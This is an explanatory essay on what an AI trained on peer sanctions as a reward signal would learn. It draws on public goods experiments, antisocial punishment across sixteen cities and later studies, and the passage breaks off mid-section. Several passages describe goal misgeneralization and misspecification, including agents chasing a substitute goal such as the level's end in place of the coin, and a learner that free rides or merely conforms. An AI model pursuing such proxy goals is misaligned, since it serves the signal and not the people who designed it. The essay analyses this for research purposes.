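# What an AI Learns When Peer Sanctions Are Its Reward Signal

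## Sanctions, reward signals, and the difference between harm and deviance

A sanction is an act by which one member of a group shows disapproval of another and leaves the target worse off. Examples include fines, downvotes, expulsions and refusing to work with someone again. Economists and psychologists study sanctions in the laboratory, mostly to find out how groups of strangers manage to cooperate. AI developers have begun to train models on reactions like these, such as a community's votes on its members' posts or a user's thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer.

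What an AI system can learn from peer sanctions depends on what people punish. If they punish acts that hurt others, a system trained to avoid punishment learns something about harm. If they punish anything unusual, it learns to be ordinary. If they punish their rivals, it learns mainly to avoid conflict with the people who punish. In a group that gets along reasonably well, it is hard to tell which is happening, because most harmful acts are also unusual.

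### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on human sanctions comes from one experiment, the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, whatever each of them put in. In the version that the Zurich economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran, four players had 20 tokens each, and a player *i* who contributed *g*ᵢ tokens earned

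πᵢ = 20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄).

A player who contributes a token gives up one token and gets back 0.4, so on any single decision the player earns more by keeping it. But the same token returns 0.4 to each of the four players, 1.6 in all, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20 tokens. If all four contribute 20, each ends with 32. If three contribute 20 and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with 24 each and the fourth ends with 44. The fourth player is a free rider, someone who contributes little or nothing and still takes an equal share of the pot.

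Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage, in which each player saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings from the first stage. The first point cost the punisher one token, and further points to the same person cost progressively more, with ten points costing 30 tokens in total. Suppose each of the three contributors above gives the free rider one point. The free rider falls from 44 tokens to 30.8, slightly less than the 32 that full cooperation would have paid, and each punisher is left with 23.

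The 112 students who took part contributed more when they could punish each other, although the usual assumption of selfish and rational players predicts no change. Punishing costs money and brings none back, so such players would never punish and, foreseeing this, would never contribute either. In groups reshuffled every round, the mean contribution was 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, it was 7.5 without and 17.0 with. By the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in the stable groups were giving all 20 tokens; in the last round without it, 53% of the same people gave nothing. The pattern was much the same in extra sessions where no two players met twice, which makes it difficult to explain the punishing as a way to get better treatment later.

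By about 2002, the accepted view was that people will pay to punish free riders and that contributions rise when punishment is possible. Later work has qualified this view, especially on why contributions rise. In the stable groups, 89% of the sanctions against players who had held something back preceded a higher contribution from the same player in the next round. In their review *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) object that these players may simply have been matching what others gave. The extra effect of punishment disappeared in two-player experiments that accounted for this. They also note that the early experiments gave targets no good way to retaliate, and that targets often do so when they can. Fehr and Gächter's groups also earned roughly 40% less in the first round with punishment than in the first round without it, and were ahead by 10 to 20% only at the end.

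### From sanctions to reward signals

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and score. The program acts, it receives a number, and the training procedure adjusts it so that acts with high numbers become more likely. The number is the reward signal. In a video game it can be the points on the screen. A tactful letter has no such counter, and there developers turn to human judgement instead. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward signal for the first model. In the most common version the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

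P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and training adjusts the scores until the predicted odds fit people's choices. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" and explains that optimising it too hard goes wrong unless something restrains the process. Learning from preferences is now one of several training stages. For tasks with checkable answers, developers also use rewards that a program can verify, but there is no such program for checking whether a remark was cruel.

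A designer can count each sanction directly as a penalty, such as minus one for every downvote, or train a reward model to predict sanctions. Both methods turn a reaction into a number, and that number is the same whether the person wanted to protect somebody, disliked the unfamiliar or wanted revenge.

To internalise a rule, as the term is used here, is to acquire a disposition that shows in behaviour when nobody is sanctioning, or when an act is harmful but not deviant, or deviant but not harmful. The definition doesn't depend on beliefs or feelings, so it applies to both people and software. Fehr and Gächter's players had internalised rather little, judging by how they behaved without sanctions. In two sessions with reshuffled groups, contributions held at around 12 tokens while punishment was possible. They dropped in the first round after the experimenters removed it, and seven rounds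 later they had settled just below 2.

The second half of the definition comes from a problem in machine learning called goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin usually lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The reward had been correct, since the agent earned it only by taking the coin, but going to the end had worked just as well in training. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the problem requires a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not afterwards. When such a substitute exists, which goal the system learns depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the model and the training algorithm.

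### Harm, deviance and the punisher's interest

A harm-tracking sanction becomes more likely the more an act damages others. A deviance-tracking sanction becomes more likely the further an act departs from what the group usually does or expects, regardless of the damage. What a group usually does can differ from what it expects. If nearly everyone in an office pads their expense claims and nearly everyone thinks this is wrong, padding follows the descriptive norm (what most members do) but breaks the injunctive norm (what most members think one ought to do). A sanction may also follow the interest of the person who imposes it, who may want revenge or want to pull down someone who is doing better.

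Fehr and Gächter's public goods game cannot show whether players punish out of anger at harm, dislike of deviance, or envy, because any of the three would produce the pattern they found. Players drew more punishment the further their contribution fell below the average of the others, by about 0.42 points per missing token in the stable groups and 0.24 in the reshuffled ones. Each missing token costs every other player 0.4 tokens, moves the low contributor further from what the group does, and makes the low contributor one token richer relative to the others, since everyone receives the same share of the pot.

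In a small questionnaire in the same paper, 33 people who had not played imagined meeting a group member who had contributed 2 francs. When the other three had contributed 14, 16 and 18, the respondents' anger averaged 5.7 on a seven-point scale. When the others had contributed 3, 5 and 7, it averaged 3.8. The free rider withheld the same amount each time, which suggests that something besides the damage affected the anger. It could have been deviance or the earnings gap, because both were smaller in the second scenario.

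Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014), in *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, designed an experiment to separate harm from deviance. Four players each chose between an investment that paid 20 cents to everyone and one that paid 30 cents to the investor alone. A fifth person watched and could fine any of them. The experimenters grouped the players after they had chosen, so that some observers saw one selfish player among three cooperators and others saw three selfish players and one cooperator. The rarity of a choice made no difference to how often observers fined it. They fined selfish players 36% of the time in both arrangements, and cooperators 2% of the time where cooperation was typical and 1% where it was not.

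The observer paid a flat 5 cents however many people they fined, whereas in most earlier experiments punishing three people cost more than punishing one. Bone and colleagues suspect that this price difference, more than any dislike of deviants, explains why common offences went unpunished in earlier studies. The observer also held $1.05, more than any player could earn in either arrangement, so they had no need to fine players to get ahead of them. This makes the experiment a good test of whether people punish harm or deviance, but a poor guide to how people punish when they compete with one another. Bone and colleagues add that the observers may have brought a norm against selfishness from ordinary life, in which case three selfish players in a group of four would still have looked like violators.

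Ten years later, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, did find some effect of deviance. Their participants played a two-person game in which each side can cooperate or exploit the other, against programmed partners who cooperated either 60% or 40% of the time. People who had cooperated were more likely to punish an exploiter when most partners cooperated. This effect was statistically reliable but tiny, far smaller than the gap between punishment of exploiters in the cooperative setting and punishment of cooperators in the exploitative one. Participants also punished cooperators more often when most partners cooperated, the opposite of what a taste for conformity predicts. Price may have played a part here too, because participants paid for each punishment separately, and punishing every exploiter would have cost more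 for someone who met 15 in 25 rounds than for someone who met 10. On balance, the two studies favour harm as the main trigger for punishment, at least where selfish acts do obvious damage. However, a 60–40 split is a weak norm, and neither study tested whether people punish harmless oddities.

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, found that victims and bystanders often paid to punish someone in secret, even though the target would never learn of it and so could not improve. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, gave 2,010 people in Britain and the United States six games in which another player might steal 20 pence. In some games the theft left the thief poorer than the victim, in others it left the thief richer, and in one the victim was a third person. Each motive for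 punishing predicts a different pattern across the twelve decisions. For instance, someone who wants revenge punishes every theft from themselves, while someone who hates to be worse off punishes only thefts that put the thief ahead.

The most common pattern was never to punish, at 42% in Britain and 45% in the United States. Of the rest, 265 people exactly fitted a pattern driven by unequal payoffs, and only 50 fitted deterrence, norm enforcement or revenge. About two in five participants fitted no pattern exactly. The games were also one-shot, so deterrence could achieve little, and roughly half of the 265 seemed to want equality for everyone and not just for themselves, which is a different motive from rivalry. Even so, whether participants punished a theft of the same size depended on who ended up richer. A reward signal built from such decisions would carry a lot of information about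 relative wealth.

Fehr and Gächter also found punishment that served the punisher's own interests. A few of their players punished people who had contributed more than average. This is now called antisocial punishment, and it is much more common in some cities than in others. The reasons Fehr and Gächter's participants gave included wanting to end up ahead and wanting revenge.

### A thousand acts

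An invented example shows how far sanctions can mislead a learner when harm and deviance mostly coincide. A group's members commit 1,000 acts: 90 harmful and rare, 10 harmful and common, 100 harmless and rare, and 800 harmless and common. The group sanctions 80% of rare acts and 5% of common ones, whether or not they are harmful.

| Kind of act | Number | Expected sanctions | Verdict of a model that condemns only rarity |
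|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and rare | 90 | 72 | Right |
| Harmful and common | 10 | 0.5 | Wrong |
| Harmless and rare | 100 | 80 | Wrong |
| Harmless and common | 800 | 40 | Right |

The group still sanctions 72.5% of the 100 harmful acts and 13.3% of the 900 harmless ones (120 acts). Anyone who compared only those two rates would conclude that the group takes harm seriously. Suppose a model is trained on these sanctions until it condemns every rare act and no common one. Its verdicts would match a correct list of which acts did harm in 890 of the 1,000 cases.

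The rarity model agrees on 890 acts, but a model that never condemned anything would agree on 900. The rarity model does catch 90 of the 100 harmful acts. All its errors are in the two mixed cells, harmful but common and harmless but rare, where it gets all 110 acts wrong. If each sanction counts as minus one, the harmful habit that everybody shares gets an average reward of -0.05, while the harmless eccentricity gets -0.80. A system trained to avoid penalties would therefore choose the harmful habit over the harmless eccentricity.

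Conversely, a group that cares only about harm can look as if it dislikes anything out of the ordinary. Suppose a second group commits the same 1,000 acts but sanctions 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, regardless of rarity. It would then sanction 40.5% of rare acts and 5.9% of common ones.

The two groups call for different remedies. In the second group, the signal is sound, so a model that condemned rarity would have misgeneralized, as the coin-seeking agent did. More examples from the mixed cells would help to correct it. In the first group, the signal is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this goal misspecification and distinguishes it from misgeneralization. More examples would only strengthen the model's tendency to condemn rarity, so the correction has to come from a source other than the group's sanctions.

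Researchers who study game-playing agents already test for this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates "non-distinguishing" levels, where a substitute goal and the true goal lead to the same behaviour, from "distinguishing" levels, where they don't. In one of its games, a mouse has to find cheese that is often in a corner. Every training method did well when the cheese was in the corner, so only levels with the cheese elsewhere could show whether a mouse was seeking the cheese or the corner.

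Detecting self-interest takes one more comparison, because a rival's sanction may depend on neither harm nor rarity. This comparison holds the act fixed and changes who is judging it or how well the target is doing. The mixed cells, which are harmful acts that everyone does and harmless acts that hardly anyone does, test whether other sanctions follow harm or rarity. That test applies to each of the cases below, whether the sanctions come from players in a laboratory, members of an online forum or users of a chatbot.

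## The sixteen-city experiment on punishing free riders and cooperators

Until 2008, most experiments in which players could punish each other took place in the United States and Western Europe, where the chance to punish had always raised contributions in stable groups. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran such an experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, including Boston, Athens, Samara, Muscat and Chengdu. In nine cities, contributions rose by more than five tokens out of 20 when players could punish. In Athens, Riyadh and Muscat they did not rise, and players there spent a good deal punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had.

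### Contributions with and without punishment

Contributions paid the same as in Fehr and Gächter's game, but the price of punishment was simpler. Players could give each other up to ten deduction points, and each point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target. Targets did not learn who had punished them. Groups kept the same members for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. All 280 groups played without punishment first, according to *Culture and cooperation* (2010), a later analysis of the same data by Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni. The students were of similar age and mostly middle class, which makes it less likely that the cities differed only because of who took part.

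The table gives each city's average contribution over the ten rounds, in tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
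| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovs'k | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, and those in Melbourne contributed the least, so the third column is not a ranking of how cooperative people in these cities are. The gap between the highest and lowest city was 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment led to an at least weakly significant increase in contributions in 11 cities and no reliable change in the other five.

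Contributions fell from round to round in almost every city when players could not punish each other, but held steady or rose in every city when they could. In Athens they held steady at a low level, with the average player keeping more than two thirds of the money.

### Who received the punishment

Players treated free riders similarly across cities, but the cities differed greatly in antisocial punishment, the punishment of someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. In Boston, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing each person who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens punishing each person who had contributed 11 to 20 less. They spent very little punishing anyone who had matched or exceeded their contribution. In some other cities, players punished such people as harshly as they punished free riders.

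Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions. The rank correlation is −0.90, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. These cities also tended to gain less from having punishment at all (−0.76). Their below-average contributors, the people punishment was supposed to correct, tended to raise their contributions less for each punishment point they received (−0.87).

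A regression on 273 groups found a similar pattern at a smaller scale. Herrmann and colleagues predicted each group's average contribution in rounds 2 to 10 from its contribution in round 1 and the punishment its members handed out. An extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with contributing 2.25 fewer tokens, and an extra point of average punishment for free riders with contributing 0.52 more. When the regression compared groups only with others in the same city, these figures fell to 1.26 and 0.48. The within-city comparison is more persuasive because nothing shared by all of a city's students can explain its results.

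Philippsen and colleagues point out that such comparisons are only correlational, so low cooperation could be either a result of antisocial punishment or a cause of it. However, the cities that later spent more on antisocial punishment had already contributed less in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had been punished (a correlation of −0.78). This suggests that low cooperation was at least partly there to begin with.

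The definition of antisocial punishment compares the target only with the punisher. If two players both contribute nothing and one punishes the other, this counts as antisocial, although the target has done the group as much damage as the rules allow. In a group whose members contribute 2, 6, 15 and 17 tokens, it also counts as antisocial if the player who gave 2 punishes the player who gave 6, although the target gave well below the average of 10. There are more opportunities for this kind of punishment in cities where many people contribute little, so some of the antisocial punishment recorded there may have come from people who punished harmful behaviour but behaved no better themselves.

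Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalyzed the same data by what the target had contributed, regardless of what the punisher had. In 14 of the 16 cities, people who contributed more received less punishment. In the other two, Riyadh and Muscat, there was no significant relationship. Andrews then grouped players by whether they gave 0, 1 to 9, 10 to 19 or all 20 tokens. Every group punished people who gave everything less often and less severely than people who gave nothing, again except in Riyadh and Muscat. Players who gave nothing did sometimes punish cooperators, but they punished each other more.

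Andrews did not mean to dispute the original findings, and the two analyses are compatible. The first shows that people in some cities often punished those who gave at least as much as they did, and that this was associated with low contributions. The second shows that sanctions in most cities still tended to increase with the harm a person did. Whether such sanctions would teach anyone to contribute depends on how steeply they increase.

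### The incentive for a reward-maximising learner

Suppose a learning program takes one of the four seats. Its reward signal is the number of tokens it holds at the end of the round, and it never punishes anyone. If it contributes *g* tokens and the other three contribute *G* between them, its expected reward is

*R* = 20 − *g* + 0.4 × (*g* + *G*) − 3 × *D*(*g*),

where *D*(*g*) is the number of deduction points it can expect from the other three together when it contributes *g*.

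An agent that raises its contribution from 5 to 15 tokens gives up ten tokens and gets four back, a net cost of six. Each deduction point it receives costs it three tokens, so the larger contribution leaves the agent better off only if it reduces the punishment from the whole group by more than two points, or 0.2 points per extra token.

In Boston, a learner would end up about 10 tokens better off by contributing 15 tokens instead of 5. This assumes that the other three players each contribute 18 tokens, the city's average, and punish at Boston's average rates. If the learner contributes 5, it is 13 tokens below the others and can expect 2.74 punishment points from each, or 8.2 in total. If it contributes 15, it is three tokens below them and can expect 0.96 from each, or 2.9 in total. The larger contribution costs it a net 6 tokens but spares it 5.3 points, which would have cost it 16 tokens.

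Now suppose the other three give the learner half a point each, however much it contributes. It always loses 4.5 tokens to punishment, and each token it contributes costs it another 0.6. Such a learner would soon contribute nothing. The punishment cannot teach it to contribute, because contributing does not reduce the punishment.

Most cities lay between these two cases. Andrews estimates that each extra token a player contributed reduced punishment by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens. If that is the reduction in what each group member spends, the three members together would send 0.15 to 0.30 fewer points, which could be above or below the learner's threshold of 0.2. If it is the reduction in the total, it is below the threshold, and the learner would earn more by free riding. Either way, people can punish low contributors more than high ones and still leave free riding as the better choice. Athens may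 be an example, since higher contributors there received less punishment but contributions stayed low.

The same sanctions can train either a contributor or a free rider, depending on whether the reward signal also includes the tokens. If a designer left out the tokens and counted each deduction point as minus one, contributing would no longer directly lower the learner's reward. Even slightly heavier punishment of low contributors would then push the learner to contribute more. On Andrews's figures, this would happen in 14 of the 16 cities. In Riyadh and Muscat, the sanctions would carry little information about contributions.

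A third kind of group punishes members who contribute more or less than the others. Suppose the other three contribute 6 tokens each, and each assigns the learner 0.1 deduction points for every token by which its contribution differs from theirs. The learner ends with 21.8 tokens if it contributes nothing, 23.6 if it contributes 6 and 10.1 if it contributes 15, so it will settle on 6. If the other three contribute 18 each and punish the same way, the learner does best at 18. In both groups it learns to match its neighbours. Anyone who saw only the second group would mistake this for a taste for cooperation, until the learner was moved to the first group and settled on 6.

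There is some evidence that such punishers exist. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) sorts the participants in the sixteen-city experiment by whom they punished. In Boston, 45% contributed and punished only people who gave less than they did, 41% contributed and never punished, 10% punished in both directions (people who gave less and people who gave more), and 4% punished only people who gave more. In Athens, 55% punished in both directions, and just 10% punished only people who gave less. The paper's term for people who punished in both directions is "norm-keepers", which suggests that they were enforcing a standard.

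That label may be too strong, because the same category includes players who dislike any departure from the usual and players who, over ten rounds, fine a free rider once and later retaliate against a high contributor. The classification also depends on opportunity. Someone who always contributes 20 tokens can never punish anybody for giving more. Few players in Boston, where the average contribution was 18, had the chance to do so, while nearly everyone in Athens did.

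In *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019) used a statistical model to sort participants into types without defining the types in advance. They found two types. About 65% of participants punished only free riders, and 35% punished both free riders and cooperators. No separate type punished only cooperators. The mixed type made up between 44% and 59% of participants in the ex-Communist and Arabic-speaking cities, and between 18% and 22% in the English-speaking, Protestant European and East Asian ones. Both types punished free riders about equally harshly, which explains why punishment of free riders varied so little from city to city. In the 2020 journal version, which first sets aside the 17.7% who never punished, the mixed type comes to 30.3%.

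A minority of this size can do a lot of damage in small groups. Groups made up entirely of the mixed type earned 41.2% less than groups made up entirely of people who punished only free riders. If a learner's three group-mates were drawn at random from the whole sample, at least one would be of the mixed type in 73% of groups, based on the 2019 estimate that 35% of the sample were of this type.

### Revenge, civic norms and trust

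Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was the most likely explanation for antisocial punishment in most cities. Free riders could not see who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors. The researchers tested this by checking whether players who received more punishment in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next, controlling for what both sides had contributed. The effect was clear when all the cities were pooled. In individual cities, it was strong in seven, weak in two, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the other seven.

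According to *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, the link between antisocial punishment and earlier punishment reached the usual 5% level of significance in only two of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, Samara and Seoul. It also reached that level in Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen, where antisocial punishment was rare. Small samples may have hidden some revenge in Athens, with 44 students, or Riyadh, with 48, but Boston and Nottingham had only 56 each, so sample size can hardly be the whole explanation. In the researchers' own experiment with 192 students in Haifa, players spent about as much on punishing cooperators in stable groups as they did when no two players ever met twice and so could not take revenge on each other.

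The researchers also tested whether civic norms and the rule of law in the players' countries helped explain how they punished. They measured civic norms with World Values Survey questions about how justifiable people find tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport. For the rule of law, they used an index that covers confidence in contracts, the police and the courts. Players from countries with stronger civic norms punished free riders more and cooperators less. In the regression that included both indicators, the coefficients for punishment of cooperators were −0.740 for civic norms and −0.618 for the rule of law. For punishment of free riders, they were 0.371 for civic norms and 0.067 for the rule of law, and the latter was not statistically significant.

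These results are less secure than the 19,850 observations behind the antisocial figures might suggest, because every student in a country gets the same two scores, so the comparison rests on about 15 countries. The standard errors treat each group of four as independent, which probably makes the links look more certain than they are. Antisocial punishment also varied with several other national indicators, including a measure of individualism. Gächter and colleagues found that cooperation was largely similar among cities from the same cultural region and differed strongly between regions. Something about the wider society therefore probably matters, but this pattern doesn't show whether it is the police, the tax system or something else.

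Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, tested another candidate, general trust in other people. Their meta-analysis pools 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 countries. On average, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations, or 0.57 after a correction for unpublished null results. The effect was larger in countries where more people say that most people can be trusted. People in such countries might rely on each other to punish free riders and might take a fine as a fair rebuke. There was also good reason to expect the opposite result, since people in a society with little trust might contribute only under threat, which would make punishment especially useful there.

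Trust alone accounted for 11% of the variation between studies, and the link held after controlling for national wealth, democracy, group size and the number of rounds. However, punishment did not raise contributions in Saudi Arabia, which had the third-highest trust score of the 18 countries. Turkey does not fit the civic-norms explanation. It had the strongest civic norms of any country in the more recent survey data that Balliet and Van Lange used, but Istanbul was among the cities where contributions stayed low.

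The meta-analysis is also only a partly independent check on the sixteen-city experiment, which supplied fifteen of its samples and the only samples for ten countries, including Greece, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. In six additional Russian samples, all from single-round games, the effect of punishment was close to zero, and slightly negative in four. Two Swiss samples from the same type of game showed a modest gain of about 0.3 standard deviations.

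The most direct challenge to the sixteen-city experiment came fifteen years later, when Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) studied 360 students from the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*. The payoffs were the same as in the original game, but each punishment point took two tokens from the target instead of three, and players could give each person at most five points. Each game lasted one round, so nobody could take revenge.

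Contrary to expectation, antisocial punishment under these conditions was similar in all four countries and, if anything, slightly higher in the United States and Britain than in Morocco and Turkey. Yet punishment still raised contributions only in the United States (from 7.1 to 8.1 tokens) and Britain (from 7.9 to 10.4). The changes in Morocco (from 4.6 to 5.4) and Turkey (from 5.7 to 5.5) were not reliable.

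Much of the difference between countries came from what people expected of each other. In the game without punishment, Weber and colleagues attribute 37% of the gap in contributions to beliefs about how much others would give and 14% to willingness to match others' contributions. When punishment was possible, American and British students expected more punishment for free riding than Moroccan and Turkish students did, although the two groups punished free riders about equally.

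This makes it risky to infer antisocial punishment from low contributions, since a group can contribute little without punishing its cooperators. It leaves open why Istanbul looked so different in 2008. Repeated play may have set off feuds that a single round cannot, but the reanalysis of the 2008 data found no reliable sign of round-to-round revenge there. The students also came from a different generation, and punishment was weaker. Antisocial punishment can occur even in a single round, and Weber and colleagues note that it did in earlier one-round games in Russia. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* reports that, in a game about stealing, punishment of partners who had not stolen was about ten times as high among participants in India as among those in the United States.

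*Punishment Strategies across Societies* reports that, in the 2008 data, people who contributed and either never punished or punished only free riders raised their contributions more in the first round with punishment than in all later rounds combined. The first increase came before anyone had been punished. These players anticipated punishment because they already knew something about people. A program without that knowledge would have to learn from the punishment it actually received, so a city's average contribution is an uncertain guide to what a program would learn from its sanctions.

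### Changing the rules for the same population

Punishment can also have different results in similar populations if the rules of the game change. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran the standard game in Southern Europe and again found that antisocial punishment held cooperation back. They then changed one rule, so that the smallest contribution in the group determined what everybody received. Under this rule, participants punished much less and contributed substantially more, and the group ended up better off.

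Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger experiment, reported in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had 2 to 20 players, games lasted 1 to 30 rounds, and only some groups could chat. The researchers tested 360 versions of the game, in pairs that differed only in whether they allowed punishment. They ran the first 320 versions once each to look for patterns, then ran 40 new ones 8 to 12 times each to check those patterns. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026.

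Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but it lowered the group's average welfare from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the second set of experiments, welfare fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop just short of statistical significance. Contributions without punishment were already much higher than in any of the 16 cities, so there was less to gain from punishment.

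The effect of punishment varied widely around the averages. It raised welfare from 0.56 to 0.80 in one cluster of similar games, a gain of 43%, and cut it from 0.78 to 0.44 in another, a loss of 44%. The loss is better established, because the second set of experiments produced another of the same size, whereas its largest gain was 29%. Both figures are extremes from a list of noisy estimates. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that real differences between settings account for only 34% to 37% of the variation in measured effects, and the rest is chance.

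To find out which features mattered, they trained a statistical model to predict welfare with punishment, then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error when scrambled | Effect on how well punishment works |
|---|---|---|
| Whether players can chat | 60% | Consistently better with chat |
| Whether money starts in the shared pot or in private accounts | 18% | Starting in the pot helps if players can give any amount, and hurts if they must give all or nothing |
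| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games help only if players can chat |
| Whether players can also reward each other | 4.6% | Consistently better with rewards |
| How much a punishment takes from its target | Close to zero | No clear effect |

The published abstract of *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026) also lists whether players must contribute all or nothing and whether they can see each other's earnings among the features that matter. The experiment does not establish why chat helps so much. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players use it to agree on what everyone should contribute and whom to punish, which would leave less room for arbitrary or vengeful sanctions. The sixteen-city experiment had no chat, so players had to guess why others had deducted points from them.

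The last row of the table surprised the researchers, who suggest that the strength of punishment may matter less than its setting, or that their model may have picked up quirks of the first set of experiments. People evidently respond to more than the size of the fine. The learner described above counts only its tokens, so the strength of punishment would matter a great deal for it. If a deduction point took one token instead of three, the learner would have to avoid six points instead of two to justify raising its contribution from 5 to 15.

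When 53 academics and 500 members of the public tried to predict the results of the second set of experiments, their average forecasts were barely better than assuming the same outcome every time. The model explained 53% of the variation, and none of the 553 people beat it. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, nevertheless warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that there is "a large gap" between these games and real settings, and advises policymakers to run their own experiments. The study also drew all its participants from similar online pools, while Herrmann and colleagues changed the city and kept the rules fixed. Nobody has yet varied both the rules and the population on this scale, so we don't know whether chat would have had the same effect in Athens as it did online.

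## Why groups punish or expel their most generous members

About 20% of all punishment in shared-pot experiments falls on the most cooperative members, and this occurs in every society where researchers have looked for it, according to The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*. These members make the other players richer, so harm does not explain the punishment. The proposed explanations are revenge, competition for status, discomfort at looking worse by comparison, dislike of unequal earnings, and dislike of anyone who departs from the group's norm. People would punish different acts depending on the motive, so an AI trained on their sanctions would learn something different in each case.

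### The curve each motive predicts

Suppose everyone in a group gives 10 of their 20 tokens except one member, whose contribution varies. The table shows how many deduction points a punisher with a single motive might assign to that member. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern in each row matters.

| Punisher's motive | Target gives 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at harm | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
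| Dislike of deviance | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dislike of unequal earnings | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rivalry for standing, or discomfort at being shown up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rivalry over money | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row comes from a standard economic model of inequality aversion, which Cheung (2012), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, applies to punishment. In a game with three players, player *i* tries to maximise

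*U*ᵢ = πᵢ − (αᵢ/2) × (total by which others are ahead) − (βᵢ/2) × (total by which others are behind),

where πᵢ is the player's own earnings, αᵢ measures how much the player dislikes being behind and βᵢ how much the player dislikes being ahead. Someone who gave four tokens less than the punisher is four tokens richer. Each deduction point costs the punisher one token and the target three, which narrows the gap by two, and two points close it. Anyone who gave more than the punisher is already poorer, and a fine would only widen the gap. Apart from special cases with several targets, the model therefore predicts no punishment of generous players at all.

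Rivalry over money predicts a flat row because, at these prices, each punishment point gains the punisher two tokens relative to the target, whatever the target contributed. Rivalry for standing predicts more punishment of generous players because they most threaten the punisher's reputation. Discomfort at being shown up predicts the same pattern, even without an audience. Revenge has no row because it depends on what the target did to the punisher earlier, so it should be absent from the first round.

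### Looking bad and being different

Parks and Stone (2010), in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, came across the problem by accident while testing whether groups would tolerate members who gave little but also took little. According to Live Science's *Moochers and Do-Gooders Both Shunned, Study Finds*, each of 104 students believed they were in a group of five, but a computer played the other four members, three moderately and one more extremely. Members received 10 points and could put any number in a bank. The experimenters doubled the bank, each member could withdraw up to a quarter of it, and whatever was left doubled again for the next round.

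The students wanted to expel members who invested a lot and withdrew little about as much as those who invested little and withdrew a lot. They were indifferent to members who withdrew as much as they invested. This indifference is hard to explain by a dislike of deviance alone, because someone who invests little and withdraws little also stands out from three moderate players.

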